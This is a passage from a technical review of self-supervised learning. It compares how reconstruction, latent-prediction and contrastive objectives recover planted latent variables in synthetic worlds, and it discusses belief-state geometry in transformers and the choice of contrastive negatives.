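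Klindt and colleagues also gave encoders too few or too many outputs. With eight latents and $M < 8$ outputs, the encoder kept an $M$-dimensional part of the latent space almost perfectly and dropped the rest, so average recovery was about $M/8$. With too many outputs, the result depended on the mixing function. The surplus outputs collapsed in one world, but in the spiral world they encoded nonlinear functions of the two latents. In both cases, the number of latents could be determined without access to the latents themselves, because the outputs stopped having equal variance once there were more outputs than latents.

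Many JEPAs include a predictor network, which the theorem leaves out. Adding one barely changed $R^2$ here, which was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a nonlinear one. The linear predictor also learned the true transition, a uniform shrinking by $\rho$. A flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted encoder without raising the loss, so recovery with the nonlinear predictor was observed in training but has not been proved.

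### What prediction and pairing each contribute

LeJEPA recovers latents only up to an unknown rotation, which can mix latents that a user wants to keep apart. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes part of this ambiguity by using matched pairs as well as predictive pairs. Predictive pairs are successive states in which every latent changes a little. Matched pairs share the values of one block of latents (the invariant block) but differ in the other (the variant block).

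In the synthetic version, an encoder trained on predictive pairs returns $\hat z = Qz$ for some unknown rotation $Q$. The researchers then freeze the encoder and take the difference between the two representations in each matched pair. The invariant latents cancel, so the differences have no component in the invariant directions. Averaging the outer products of these differences gives a matrix whose eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues span the invariant block, and the other eigenvectors span the variant block. The proof requires that the pairs together vary in every variant direction. If camera angle and lighting always changed in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two would stay constant and be mistaken for an invariant latent.

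Hua and colleagues tested this with eight Gaussian latents, four in each block. All the methods in the comparison shared one frozen encoder, from which a linear regression recovered the full set of latents with an $R^2$ of 0.998. They differed only in how they assigned directions to the two blocks:

| Method | Invariant $R^2$, default world | Invariant $R^2$, densely mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, no matched pairs | 0.961 | 0.678 |
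| Shuffled matched pairs | 0.713 | 0.660 |
| SplitJEPA | 0.998 | 0.977 |

LeJEPA's score of 0.961 in the default world looks surprisingly high for a method that has no information about the blocks. A uniformly random rotation would give four of the eight outputs an average $R^2$ of 0.5 for the invariant latents. The default mixing function apparently leaves the blocks partly aligned with the encoder's outputs, because LeJEPA's score fell to 0.678 in the densely mixed world, where all the latents are mixed together first. The densely mixed world is therefore the fairer test, and the matched pairs made a much larger difference there.

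In this world, the pairs used for prediction make the encoder retain the latents, and the matched pairs determine its choice of coordinates. When the matched pairs were removed, the encoder recovered the full set of latents equally well, but the two blocks leaked into each other. When the predictive term was removed, the encoder recovered the full set less well, and the block scores were no longer meaningful because its output was no longer a rotation of the latents. Dropping both the Gaussian penalty and the whitening step barely changed the average block scores but made the results less stable.

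The second step depends on the first. In single runs with increasingly strong nonlinear mixing, $R^2$ for the full set of latents fell from 0.998 to 0.957 and then to 0.877, while leakage between the blocks rose.

Hua and colleagues also compared SplitJEPA with V3, an encoder–decoder method for separating content from style. They measured how many observations each method needed for the average $R^2$ of the two blocks to reach 0.99. SplitJEPA reached this threshold in all five runs and V3 in three, and SplitJEPA needed about a sixth as many observations as V3. This is weak evidence against reconstruction because SplitJEPA received pairs with shared content, while V3 received groups with shared style. V3 also rounds vectors to entries in a learned list, which suits discrete content better than the continuous latents of this world.

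### Belief states in networks trained on next-token prediction

For next-step prediction, the quantity to look for is the belief state, which researchers can calculate exactly for a planted hidden Markov process.

With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. Bayes' rule assigns each sequence of tokens a point, and together the points form a pattern. Shai and colleagues looked for this pattern in a transformer's residual stream, the vector that its layers read and update in turn (*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, 2024). They found a linear map from the residual stream's activations to the calculated beliefs, although the training data consisted only of tokens.

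The full belief can contain more information than is needed to compute the next token's probabilities, so Shai and colleagues take their result as evidence that such networks represent the whole future. They expected other architectures trained to predict future tokens to have the same geometry, and later work found it in recurrent networks.

The model recovers a belief about the planted state, not the state itself. Experiments showed that this belief has a linear form, which the proof about optimal prediction did not guarantee.

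*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer arrives at this geometry. Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, but a transformer processes a whole context in parallel. The paper predicts the patterns that this constraint should produce in intermediate layers. On its account, attention moves information within the space of beliefs, and later computation completes the geometry. A probe of an early layer could therefore miss a belief that the network represents in a later layer. These intermediate patterns are specific to transformers, although the final pattern is the same for every architecture.

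Other work studies worlds with several parts. Ten lamps with two colours each have 1,024 joint states, so a belief over all of them takes 1,023 numbers to specify. If the lamps remain independent given the observations, ten probabilities contain the same information. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers learn this factored form. The paper also extends the theory from ordinary hidden Markov models to a broader class, in which a predictive vector replaces the list of probabilities. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the question to interacting agents, where one agent's behaviour becomes part of what the other must predict. A factored belief comes closer to recovering each latent separately than a linear map alone would guarantee.

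For a pretrained language model, nobody knows the hidden process, so researchers can't calculate beliefs to compare with the activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead searches directly for simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The method groups these features, fits a simplex to each group and then tests whether positions inside the simplex help predict the model's behaviour.

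The test is necessary because a simplex can appear even when the model represents no belief state. Several features may each cover a different range of one ordinary variable and together trace the same shape. In that case, the best single feature predicts as well as the position in the simplex. The method passed a check on a toy model with known geometry. In language models, only one group of features had support from both prediction and interventions on the activations. So far, the evidence for belief states is much stronger in planted worlds than outside them.

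### Why high scores in these worlds do not rank the objectives

Each of these worlds suits the objective under test. Uniform latents with von Mises–Fisher partners fit InfoNCE, Gaussian latents that all change at the same speed fit LeJEPA, and a hidden Markov process fits next-token prediction. The researchers usually matched the number of outputs to the number of latents. Klindt and colleagues even gave the encoder the inverse architecture of the mixing function in their test with up to 4,096 latents, so that any failure would come from training and not from a lack of flexibility.

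These choices are right for testing a proof, but they mean that scores from different worlds can't be compared. InfoNCE recovers 10 latents with an $R^2$ of 99.42% in Zimmermann and colleagues' world, and 128 latents with an $R^2$ of 56.7% in Klindt and colleagues' world. The two experiments differ in the number of latents, their distribution and the similarity function, and the second score may be due more to an untuned width than to the objective.

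The worlds also give an encoder little reason to omit a latent. In most of them, every planted latent persists to some degree across the pair and the encoder has room for all of them, so encoding everything is a good solution for almost any objective. In the three-latent world, by contrast, the objectives differed because the encoder had to leave something out. Also, only SlowVAE and V3 use reconstruction here, and each adds its own assumptions about how latents change or its own grouping of the data.

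## Experiments that change only the objective

The fairest way to compare objectives is to give every model the same encoder and the same world, and change only the loss. Few researchers have done this with planted latents. Two of the clearest attempts seem to contradict each other. In one, models trained on reconstruction keep the important latent and models trained on prediction lose it. The result is reversed in the other because the researchers planted a different latent.

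### A visible bit that nobody can predict

Pendharkar built a world of 12-by-12-pixel greyscale images. The background is a sum of four wave patterns that shift in a fixed way from frame to frame, so a model can learn to predict it completely. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner shows the planted bit.

An agent acts at every step, and the bit can be controllable, relevant, both or neither. If it is controllable, the agent's action determines its next value. If it is relevant, the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the bit. For uncontrollable bits, a third setting fixes the probability that the bit repeats its last value. At 0.5 the next value is a coin flip, and at 1 the bit never changes. Changing this probability doesn't change how the bit affects the reward, so if an encoder drops the bit only when it is unpredictable, irrelevance can't be the reason.

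The six objectives are reconstruction of the current frame, plain latent prediction, and four variants of latent prediction. The first variant gives the predictor the agent's action. Two others also infer the action from the representations, and the last learns from reward labels. A seventh encoder, trained on the bit itself, serves as a ceiling. Each run used 20,000 transitions, 4,000 training steps and, by default, a bottleneck width of 128.

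The table gives linear-probe accuracy, averaged over three seeds, with uncontrollable bits at a repeat probability of 0.5. Chance is 0.50.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction, given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
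| Controllability-based | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Reward-trained | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Supervised ceiling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the main result, that reconstruction keeps a bit that determines the reward and plain latent prediction loses it (a separate table for this case gives 0.51 instead of 0.52). The estimated mutual information is consistent with this, at 0.69 nats for reconstruction and 0.00 for latent prediction. The encoders that lost the bit had not collapsed, since their effective rank was between 38 and 42. In a second environment, a small gridworld, plain latent prediction again scored 0.51 and reconstruction scored 1.00.

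Inverse dynamics scores 1.00 in the last column only because the agent's actions in those runs usually matched the bit, which made them a noisy label for it. With random actions, the score fell to 0.52.

For the reward-free objectives, the four columns compare only two distinct conditions, controllable and uncontrollable. Relevance affects only the reward, which these objectives don't use. With random actions, a relevant bit and an irrelevant bit that are equally controllable therefore create the same training problem, and their scores match.

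The reconstruction task was also easy. Each wave pattern needs at most two linear directions, one for its sine and one for its cosine, so the background and the bit together need about nine, far fewer than a width of 128 allows. Pendharkar varied the width for plain latent prediction and the reward-trained variant, but not for reconstruction, so the experiment doesn't show what an autoencoder would drop if the width were too small to encode everything.

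### More width and a few reward labels

If latent prediction had dropped the bit for lack of space, a wider bottleneck should have helped. It made almost no difference:

| Bottleneck width | Latent prediction | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

According to the theory of latent prediction, this happens because an output that encodes a coin flip adds an error that no predictor can remove. Extra outputs can instead encode nonlinear functions of the predictable background, such as the polynomials of the slowest latent in the three-latent world.

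The reward-trained variant needed few labels to keep the bit. Probe accuracy was 0.72 with rewards on 1% of transitions, 0.77 with 2% (400 labelled transitions), and 1.00 with 5%. The 2% result is just above the retention threshold of 0.75, but the probe was still wrong almost a quarter of the time.

These labels are also unusually informative. Because there are only two possible actions, the action and the reward together determine the bit exactly, so a reward label is about as good as a label for the bit itself. In most control problems the reward depends on many variables and arrives late, so the 2% figure probably wouldn't apply to them.

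### Did the objective or the training lose the bit?

In Pendharkar's table, plain and action-conditioned latent prediction both score 0.51 on the controllable, relevant bit. This contradicts his claim in the introduction that the bit is a trivial case that every objective keeps.

The theory predicts the low score for plain latent prediction. The actions are random and the predictor doesn't receive them, so it also has no way to predict the next value of a controllable bit. The action-conditioned predictor's result is harder to explain, because that predictor receives the action and could predict the bit perfectly. Encoding the bit would then add no prediction error and would give the anti-collapse term another independent direction. But the background may already provide enough directions, so dropping the bit may not increase the loss.

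The controllability-based objective gives stronger evidence of a training problem. It includes a head that predicts the agent's action from the representations. The background moves the same way whatever the agent does, so only the change in a controllable bit reveals the action, and an encoder that minimises the action-prediction error has to keep that bit. One of the three runs reached an accuracy of 1.00 and the other two stayed near chance (mean 0.67, standard deviation 0.23), so those two apparently missed a solution that would have lowered the loss.

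One possible reason is that a partly learned solution gives the network little training signal. If one action flips the bit, the other leaves it alone, and actions are random, neither the present value of the bit nor the next value helps predict the action on its own. The network has to encode both and compare them before its error falls. The runs with informative actions fit this explanation, because the present frame alone gave a clue to the action and all three inverse-dynamics runs kept the controllable bit.

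So an encoder in this setup can lose a bit even when keeping it would lower the loss, and a score near chance isn't enough to show that the objective is responsible. For the unpredictable bit, theory as well as the scores points to the objective, which makes that explanation more convincing. A direct test would start latent prediction from the supervised encoder, which already represents the bit. If further training erased the bit, the cause would be the objective rather than the difficulty of finding the bit. Testing an untrained encoder, one of the controls listed for the three-latent world, would also help, because a random network might preserve information about such a visible patch without any training.

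### Figures that need checking

Pendharkar repeated the test in a third environment, SwitchColor, which has 32 by 32 pixel images. For plain latent prediction there at a repeat probability of 0.5, the paper gives a score of $0.61 \pm 0.13$ in an appendix but 0.52 in the table of bottleneck widths, at the default width of 128. It doesn't explain the difference.

A mean of 0.61 with that spread over three runs would result from two runs at about 0.52 and one at about 0.79. The third run would count as retaining a supposedly unlearnable bit under this objective. With only three seeds, one such run matters, although the main conclusion doesn't depend on SwitchColor.

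The gridworld scores also vary, with action-conditioned latent prediction reaching $0.61 \pm 0.08$ and inverse dynamics $0.60 \pm 0.10$. Pendharkar suggests that in some runs the random actions happened to carry some information about the bit. But over 20,000 random transitions, a chance correlation would typically be about 0.007, which seems too small to raise accuracy by ten points. Differences in initialisation are at least as plausible an explanation.

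In SwitchColor, latent prediction recovered the bit with a probe score of 1.00 when the repeat probability was 1. The natural latent theorems suggest this result, because a bit that stays constant within a sequence but differs between sequences is an exact natural latent between frames. The result would also support Pendharkar's claim that predictability, not relevance, determines what the encoder keeps. However, the paper doesn't report how often the bit is redrawn in this setting. If all the test frames came from one sequence, the bit would have the same value in each, and a probe could score 1.00 by always guessing that value. Mutual information would settle this, because it would be zero if the bit had only one value, but the paper doesn't give it for this setting. Scores at repeat probabilities such as 0.7 or 0.9 would be more informative than those at 0.5 and 1, the only two the paper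 reports.

These results come from a single-author preprint that used very small images. Pendharkar presents the work as proof that the failure can occur and makes no claim about how often it would occur in natural data. None of the six objectives is contrastive or predicts the pixels of the next frame.

### A predictable signal among a hundred noisy numbers

Scardecchia and Yang built the opposite case, in which the latent of interest is the only predictable part of the observation. Each observation contains 102 numbers, of which two give the position of a point in the plane and the other 100 are noise, redrawn at every step. An action moves the point by 0.3 along one of the axes, so $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$ exactly.

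In this world, the point's new position is an exact natural latent over two parts, where the first is the present observation together with the action and the second is the next observation. The position can be computed from either part, and the two parts are independent given the position because the noise is drawn afresh each time. By the earlier argument about natural latents, a near-optimal InfoNCE encoder must encode the position, while an autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck need not.

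The encoder minimised a weighted sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{temp}},$$

where the first is the loss of a variational autoencoder and the second is InfoNCE between the present observation and the next one, with the action included. The negatives were the other 255 transitions in the batch. Scardecchia and Yang tested bottleneck widths of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 and six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, each with three seeds. They then froze each encoder and trained separate networks to read the position, rebuild the observation and predict the next representation.

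Reconstruction alone recovered the position only when the representation was nearly as large as the observation, because all 102 observed numbers have almost the same variance. Encoding the position therefore reduces the loss about as much as encoding noise, as in the rescaled three-latent world. A linear encoder that picks $d$ directions at random keeps on average $d/102$ of the position's variance, which is 10% for $d = 10$, 49% for $d = 50$ and 98% for $d = 100$.

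The variances are not exactly equal. Each action adds 0.045 to the variance of each position coordinate, so that variance averages about 1.02 over the observations the encoder receives. With unlimited data, this small excess would make a linear autoencoder select the position first. But in a sample of 20,000 independent observations, sampling error obscures this difference. The estimated variances along the principal directions range from about 0.86 to 1.15 even when every true variance is 1.

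The contrastive loss alone had the opposite effect. The encoder kept the position, which was the only predictable part of the observation, and dropped most of the rest. At a width of 100, the errors for the position and for the next representation were about 100 times smaller than with reconstruction, but a decoder could rebuild very little of the observation.

### What the combined loss gains

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the encoder recovered the position at every width. At a width of 100, it also reconstructed the observation nearly as well as the pure autoencoder, while the error in predicting its next representation was almost 50 times lower. Scardecchia and Yang conclude that a representation can be both informative and predictable.

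It may seem odd that an encoder can keep nearly all the noise and still be easy to predict. A calculation with a simple linear encoder shows how this can happen. Suppose that 98 of the 100 outputs carry noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other two carry the position with a standard deviation of $k$. Only the noise is unpredictable, so the prediction error, as a share of the total variance, is

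$$\frac{98}{98 + 2k^2}.$$

This is 0.98 for $k = 1$ and 0.02 for $k = 49$, which is 49 times lower. In the second case, the encoder has only made the position larger relative to the noise, which a decoder can reverse, so it has learned nothing extra. The improvement in predictability could therefore come mostly from a change of coordinates rather than from what the encoder retains. The error in reading the position is the better test of retention, and it also improved.

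Equal variances also make combining the two losses look especially good. At a width of 10, any ten directions reconstruct the observation about equally well, so the contrastive loss can determine which directions the model keeps with little effect on reconstruction error. If each noise coordinate had a variance of 9, keeping a position coordinate instead of a noise coordinate would add 8 to the squared error, and the two losses would conflict.

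The tuning also gave the method some help that a researcher without access to the latents wouldn't have. Scardecchia and Yang chose the temperature of the contrastive loss and the weight of the autoencoder's KL penalty by checking how well the network predicted the planted position on validation data, then kept both fixed in all the runs.

Scardecchia and Yang's experiments on videos of a robot arm show the conflict that is absent from the synthetic world. These videos have no planted latents, so they scored each frozen representation by how accurately a separate video model predicted future frames from it. They first trained every encoder to the same reconstruction error. On videos from unfamiliar robot setups, adding latent prediction then lowered the video model's squared pixel error by 14% and adding contrastive prediction lowered it by about 8%, while adding pixel prediction raised it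 by 1%. Compared with reconstruction alone, latent prediction needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the same reconstruction error, and contrastive prediction about 22 times as many. In a second comparison, all encoders had the same number of updates and a decoder that also received a past frame. On unfamiliar setups, inverse dynamics lowered the error by 11% and latent prediction by 12%, relative to reconstruction with the same decoder. These results show that the objective affects how useful a representation is for prediction, but they do not show which variables of the scene the representation contains.

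### Noise that is strong and predictable

In Scardecchia and Yang's world, the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, so a predictive objective can easily separate it from the signal. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) tested a harder case, a "noisy TV" whose distractions can have a much higher variance than the signal. It found that latent prediction filtered out the distractions, while the generative baselines were overwhelmed by them. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) used a similar world to test whether reconstruction itself caused such failures.

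Their world has eight latents. Four form the signal, which rotates steadily and shrinks by a factor $\alpha$ at each step, and fresh noise is added at each step. The other four are distractors with an autocorrelation of 0.9, and $\sigma$ sets their strength. A linear map combines all eight into 20 observed numbers. The encoders have width four, just enough for the signal.

As $\sigma$ rose, the signal's $R^2$ fell almost to zero for a variational autoencoder but stayed high for a JEPA. Potapov and colleagues questioned this result because only the JEPA had learned from the order of the frames. When they also trained the autoencoder to predict the next frame, its $R^2$ usually stayed between 10% and 20%.

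This partial recovery fits the rule from the three-latent world, where a next-frame predictor with squared error keeps the latents with the highest $\rho^2 v$. For the distractors, this quantity grows with $\sigma^2$, so a strong distractor with an autocorrelation of 0.9 outranks the signal in next-frame prediction as well as in reconstruction. The strength of the distractors doesn't affect a latent predictor such as the JEPA, as long as it can separate them from the signal. With the best linear predictor, the unexplained share of variance is $1 - \alpha^2$ for the signal and $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ for the distractors, so the JEPA should recover the signal rather than the distractors only if the signal is more predictable, which requires $\alpha$ above 0.9.

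Random projections, which involve no training, scored higher than both autoencoders. A random projection mixes signal and distractors and so keeps a little of each, whereas the trained autoencoder had learned to use its outputs for the distractors. The objective seems to have caused the loss of signal here, because training made the representation worse than no training.

At high noise levels, the first four principal components from PCA performed about as badly as the variational autoencoder, but components five to eight contained the signal and scored higher than the JEPA. An autoencoder of width eight could therefore have kept both the signal and the distractors. The narrower bottleneck lost the signal because the signal contributed less to reconstruction than the distractors did.

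Potapov and colleagues used this to design an autoencoder with more than four outputs, all used to reconstruct the observation. A trained gate selects four of them to pass to a predictor. On this data, the gated autoencoder performed better than the other autoencoders and the JEPA, except when there were no distractors. The gate must be given the number of signal variables, and the test covers only a linear world, so the result mainly shows that reconstruction and prediction can be combined when the bottleneck is wide enough. Scores also varied considerably between runs.

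### Physical states and moving objects

A simulated body has many latents of different kinds, so it is a better test of general retention than one bit or one moving point. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two identical video encoders on recordings of a simulated two-legged walker. One reconstructed the video, and the other predicted the representations of masked regions from the rest of the clip. Both had the same bottleneck, which rounded each output to one of a few allowed values.

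A linear probe then predicted 24 variables of the walker's physical state, including its height and the orientations and velocities of its body parts. The average $R^2$ was 0.78 for reconstruction and 0.47 for latent prediction. When the probe predicted the walker's action, $R^2$ was 0.44 for reconstruction and 0.23 for latent prediction.

Yet latent prediction did better in long forecasts. Kosova and Croce trained a network to predict each kind of representation one step ahead, then fed its predictions back into it. They compared the resulting error with the error of predicting each step from the true preceding representation. Over 47 steps, it averaged 6.5 times as large for the latent-prediction encoder and 8.0 times as large for the autoencoder. The latent-prediction encoder's representations also changed less when the researchers added noise to the pictures. Scardecchia and Yang found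 the same trade-off on the robot videos, but Kosova and Croce also measured the information lost.

The average over 24 variables doesn't show which ones latent prediction dropped. Losing fast velocities but keeping slow orientations would support the theory, while a uniform loss would not. The encoder may also still represent some variables nonlinearly. Masking about 90% of each frame, as in the original method, made the predictive encoder unstable, so Kosova and Croce reduced the masking to about half and randomly shifted the images. The gap of 0.31 may partly reflect these choices, and it comes from a single environment.

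Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects*, compared four objectives on the same five sets of synthetic videos of several objects moving or interacting. The models were an ordinary autoencoder, an autoencoder that predicts the next frame, a contrastive learner trained on altered copies of a frame, and a contrastive learner that predicts the next frame's representation.

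The test changes one object in a picture and uses a linear classifier to identify that object from the absolute change in each learned number. The contrastive predictor scored close to 100% in the two simplest worlds and about 70% in the harder ones. The contrastive learner without prediction stayed near chance. The autoencoder that predicted the next frame separated objects better than the one that rebuilt the current frame. In the two simplest worlds, the autoencoders generally scored below the contrastive predictor. Learning to predict therefore made a large difference among both the contrastive models and the autoencoders.

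This test doesn't measure how well an encoder recovers each latent. An encoder that represented each object's position but not its size or angle could still identify an object that had moved. An encoder that blends objects can also pass if each object changes the learned numbers in characteristic proportions. Saanum and colleagues confirm that the representations of different objects overlapped even when the classifier could tell them apart.

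Saanum and colleagues also measured whether different models represented the same pairs of pictures as similar, which bears on the natural abstraction view. As the training data grew, the contrastive predictor's distances between pictures came to correlate strongly (about 0.8) with those of a model that stores each object separately. The autoencoder's correlation with that model was much lower and did not grow in the same way. They infer that more data makes representations more alike only when combined with a suitable loss. But the object-by-object model was also trained with the contrastive loss, so the higher correlation may partly reflect a shared objective. Either way, training on the same world was not enough to make the representations converge.

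### The comparison that is still missing

A short search found no study that trains reconstruction, next-step prediction and contrastive models on the same world and measures how well each model recovers every planted latent. Saanum and colleagues come closest in the range of objectives, and Kosova and Croce come closest in the number of latents. The KITTI Masks experiments used matched encoders for a contrastive model and a reconstruction-based model, but did not include a plain next-step predictor.

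*Contrastive World Models* (2026) compares pixel reconstruction, latent prediction and contrastive learning in otherwise matched agents trained on three simulated control tasks. Task success can't replace a recovery score for each latent variable, because an agent may make a simulated cheetah run well while ignoring much of the cheetah's surroundings, or may encode a variable that its controller never uses.

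The existing experiments cover parts of the four-latent design proposed earlier, which combines high and low variance with high and low predictability. Potapov and colleagues changed the variance of the distractors while keeping their predictability fixed. Pendharkar varied predictability while keeping the appearance of the bit fixed. None of these experiments crossed the two properties and trained all three kinds of learner at several bottleneck widths. The linear version would take only a few minutes to run, and the theory already predicts its results, so any disagreement would point to a problem in training. The same design with rendered images would be more informative, since the theory doesn't predict how strongly a deep network's inductive biases would counteract the effect of the loss.

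## Experiments that change only the pairs being compared

The InfoNCE formula doesn't specify where the negatives come from. In a collection of videos, they can be frames from other videos or other frames from the same video. This choice alone can change which latents an encoder keeps.

### A moving dot and a fixed background

The problem appeared early in work on joint-embedding predictors. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) made 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square, with a random action setting each step. They filled the background with noise, which they either redrew for every frame or drew once per video, so that it differed only between videos. They trained latent predictors with either VICReg's penalties or InfoNCE, whose negatives came from the other videos in the batch.

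A linear probe could recover the dot's position when the noise changed in every frame but not when the noise was fixed, even though the researchers tried 100 hyperparameter settings for each type and level of noise. A model trained to predict pixels kept information about the dot until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

Sobal and colleagues explain the failure with an encoder that copies noise values from the picture. Its output never changes within a video, so a predictor that returns its input has zero error. The copied values vary between videos and are independent of each other, which satisfies VICReg's penalties. If the noise is Gaussian, the vectors of copied values spread evenly over a sphere once scaled to the same length, so the encoder is optimal for InfoNCE too. This argument shows only that a useless encoder can reach the minimum loss, but the experiments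 suggest that training does end up near such solutions.

In a second world, the planted latents were the positions of three dots in a square with sides of length 1. Known actions moved the first dot, unknown random steps moved the second, and the third stayed still within each video but changed position between videos. The table gives the root-mean-square error of a linear probe on representations that the predictor rolled forward from the first frame.

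| Training | Action-controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Latent prediction with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

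Sobal and colleagues call the pixel method "reconstruction", but its decoder rebuilds later frames from predicted representations, so it is a form of next-step prediction. Adding an ordinary autoencoder would complete the missing three-way comparison described in the previous section.

The VICReg model located the action-controlled dot less accurately than an untrained network did. The InfoNCE model had an error of 0.193 for both moving dots, close to the supervised network's 0.180 for the random dot, whose later steps no model can predict. The InfoNCE model may therefore have kept the moving dots' starting positions without learning how actions change them.

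### Negatives from the same trajectory

In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) reused the single-dot world and the InfoNCE predictor but changed the negatives. For frame $t$ of a trajectory, the standard loss uses *across-trajectory negatives*, which are frame $t$ of every other trajectory in the batch. The alternative uses *within-trajectory negatives*, which are the other frames of the same trajectory.

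They ran the same comparison on real videos of a pendulum, with a different architecture called DySIB. DySIB compresses two successive frames into a small Gaussian representation and predicts the representation of the next two.

To both sets of videos they added noise whose strength and persistence they could adjust. Each pixel's noise follows

$$\eta_t = \mu + \alpha(\eta_{t-1} - \mu) + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,(\xi_t - \mu),$$

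where $\xi_t$ is a fresh random value with mean $\mu$. They multiplied $\eta_t$ by a strength $\sigma$ and added it to the frame. The noise is new in every frame at $\alpha = 0$ and fixed throughout the trajectory at $\alpha = 1$. In between, its correlation time is $\tau = -1/\ln\alpha$, the number of frames over which the correlation falls to about 37%.

With across-trajectory negatives, the probe error stayed close to that of a supervised encoder in both systems under changing noise, but under fixed noise it rose with $\sigma$ until it was near chance. Within-trajectory negatives kept the error close to the supervised baseline for both kinds of noise, at every strength tested. For the pendulum, the baseline was worse under fixed noise because the noise hid the same parts of the picture in both input frames.

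The failure is easy to see when the pendulum encoder outputs only two numbers. Without noise, the representations form a ring, and position on the ring follows the pendulum's angle. The ring stays intact when the noise changes over time. When the noise is fixed within each trajectory and negatives are drawn across trajectories, the ring breaks into separate clusters, one for each trajectory's noise pattern. Drawing negatives from within the same trajectory restores the ring.

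The clusters keep some information about the motion. Each trajectory traces an arc that reflects how the angle changes, but the arcs don't line up across trajectories. A probe fitted separately to each trajectory might therefore recover the angle where a shared probe fails.

For the dot, Gulati and Nemenman report the lowest probe error from 50 hyperparameter settings. This strengthens the negative result, since even the best setting failed with across-trajectory negatives. But it makes the positive result more optimistic, because they chose the setting using the planted positions, as in Scardecchia and Yang's tuning. The five best settings showed the same pattern, though.

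### Why a shared feature cancels

Suppose the similarity score of a pair is a sum of two parts, $b$ from the noise pattern and $m$ from the dot. A dot product has this form if the encoder stores the two in separate coordinates. When all negatives come from the same trajectory and the noise is fixed, every candidate has the same $b$, and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{b+m^+}}{e^{b+m^+}+\sum_i e^{b+m_i^-}} = \frac{e^{m^+}}{e^{m^+}+\sum_i e^{m_i^-}} .$$

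Encoding the noise then can't lower the loss. If all representations must have the same length, encoding the noise can raise the loss, because it leaves less of that length for encoding the dot.

With across-trajectory negatives, the noise differs between candidates. Suppose an encoder that ignores the dot can use the noise to score each of 255 negatives 10 below the positive. Its loss is then $\log(1 + 255e^{-10}) \approx 0.012$ nats, compared with 5.5 for blind guessing, so adding the dot's position could lower the loss by at most 0.012. With a finite batch, an encoder can therefore bring the loss almost to zero using the noise alone. The earlier argument that a near-optimal InfoNCE encoder must keep all information shared between frames, including the dot's position, assumes unlimited negatives.

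The noise can also fill the representation, because each frame has 784 pixels with independent noise and the dot encoder has only 512 outputs. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) cites a case in which even a small fixed pattern took over most of a latent predictor's representation. The paper explains that every detail of such a pattern predicts its own next value perfectly.

Changing the negatives also changes the information that the loss measures. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, call the fixed part of a trajectory its context $C$. If every frame $X$ reveals $C$, the information that it shares with a later frame $X'$ once the context is known is

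$$I(X;X' \mid C) = I(X;X') - I(X';C).$$

In the ball scene, suppose the lamp stays red or blue throughout a clip and the ball stays on the same side of the track with probability 0.9 per frame. Successive frames then share 1 bit of information through the lamp's colour and 0.53 bits through the ball's side. If the negatives come only from clips with the same lamp colour as the positive pair, only the ball's 0.53 bits are left for the encoder to capture.

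### Where within-trajectory negatives struggle

Gulati and Nemenman next varied the correlation time $\tau$ of the noise in 17-frame dot videos. With across-trajectory negatives, the error rose steadily to near chance as $\tau$ increased. With within-trajectory negatives, the error was low when $\tau$ was very short or very long, and peaked when $\tau$ was close to the length of the trajectory.

At $\alpha = 0.94$, for example, $\tau$ is about 16 frames. The noise has a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring frames but only 0.37 between the first and last. The noise is therefore predictable over one step, yet changes enough to distinguish the positive from many of the negatives. The peak was barely noticeable up to about $\sigma = 2$ and grew with stronger noise.

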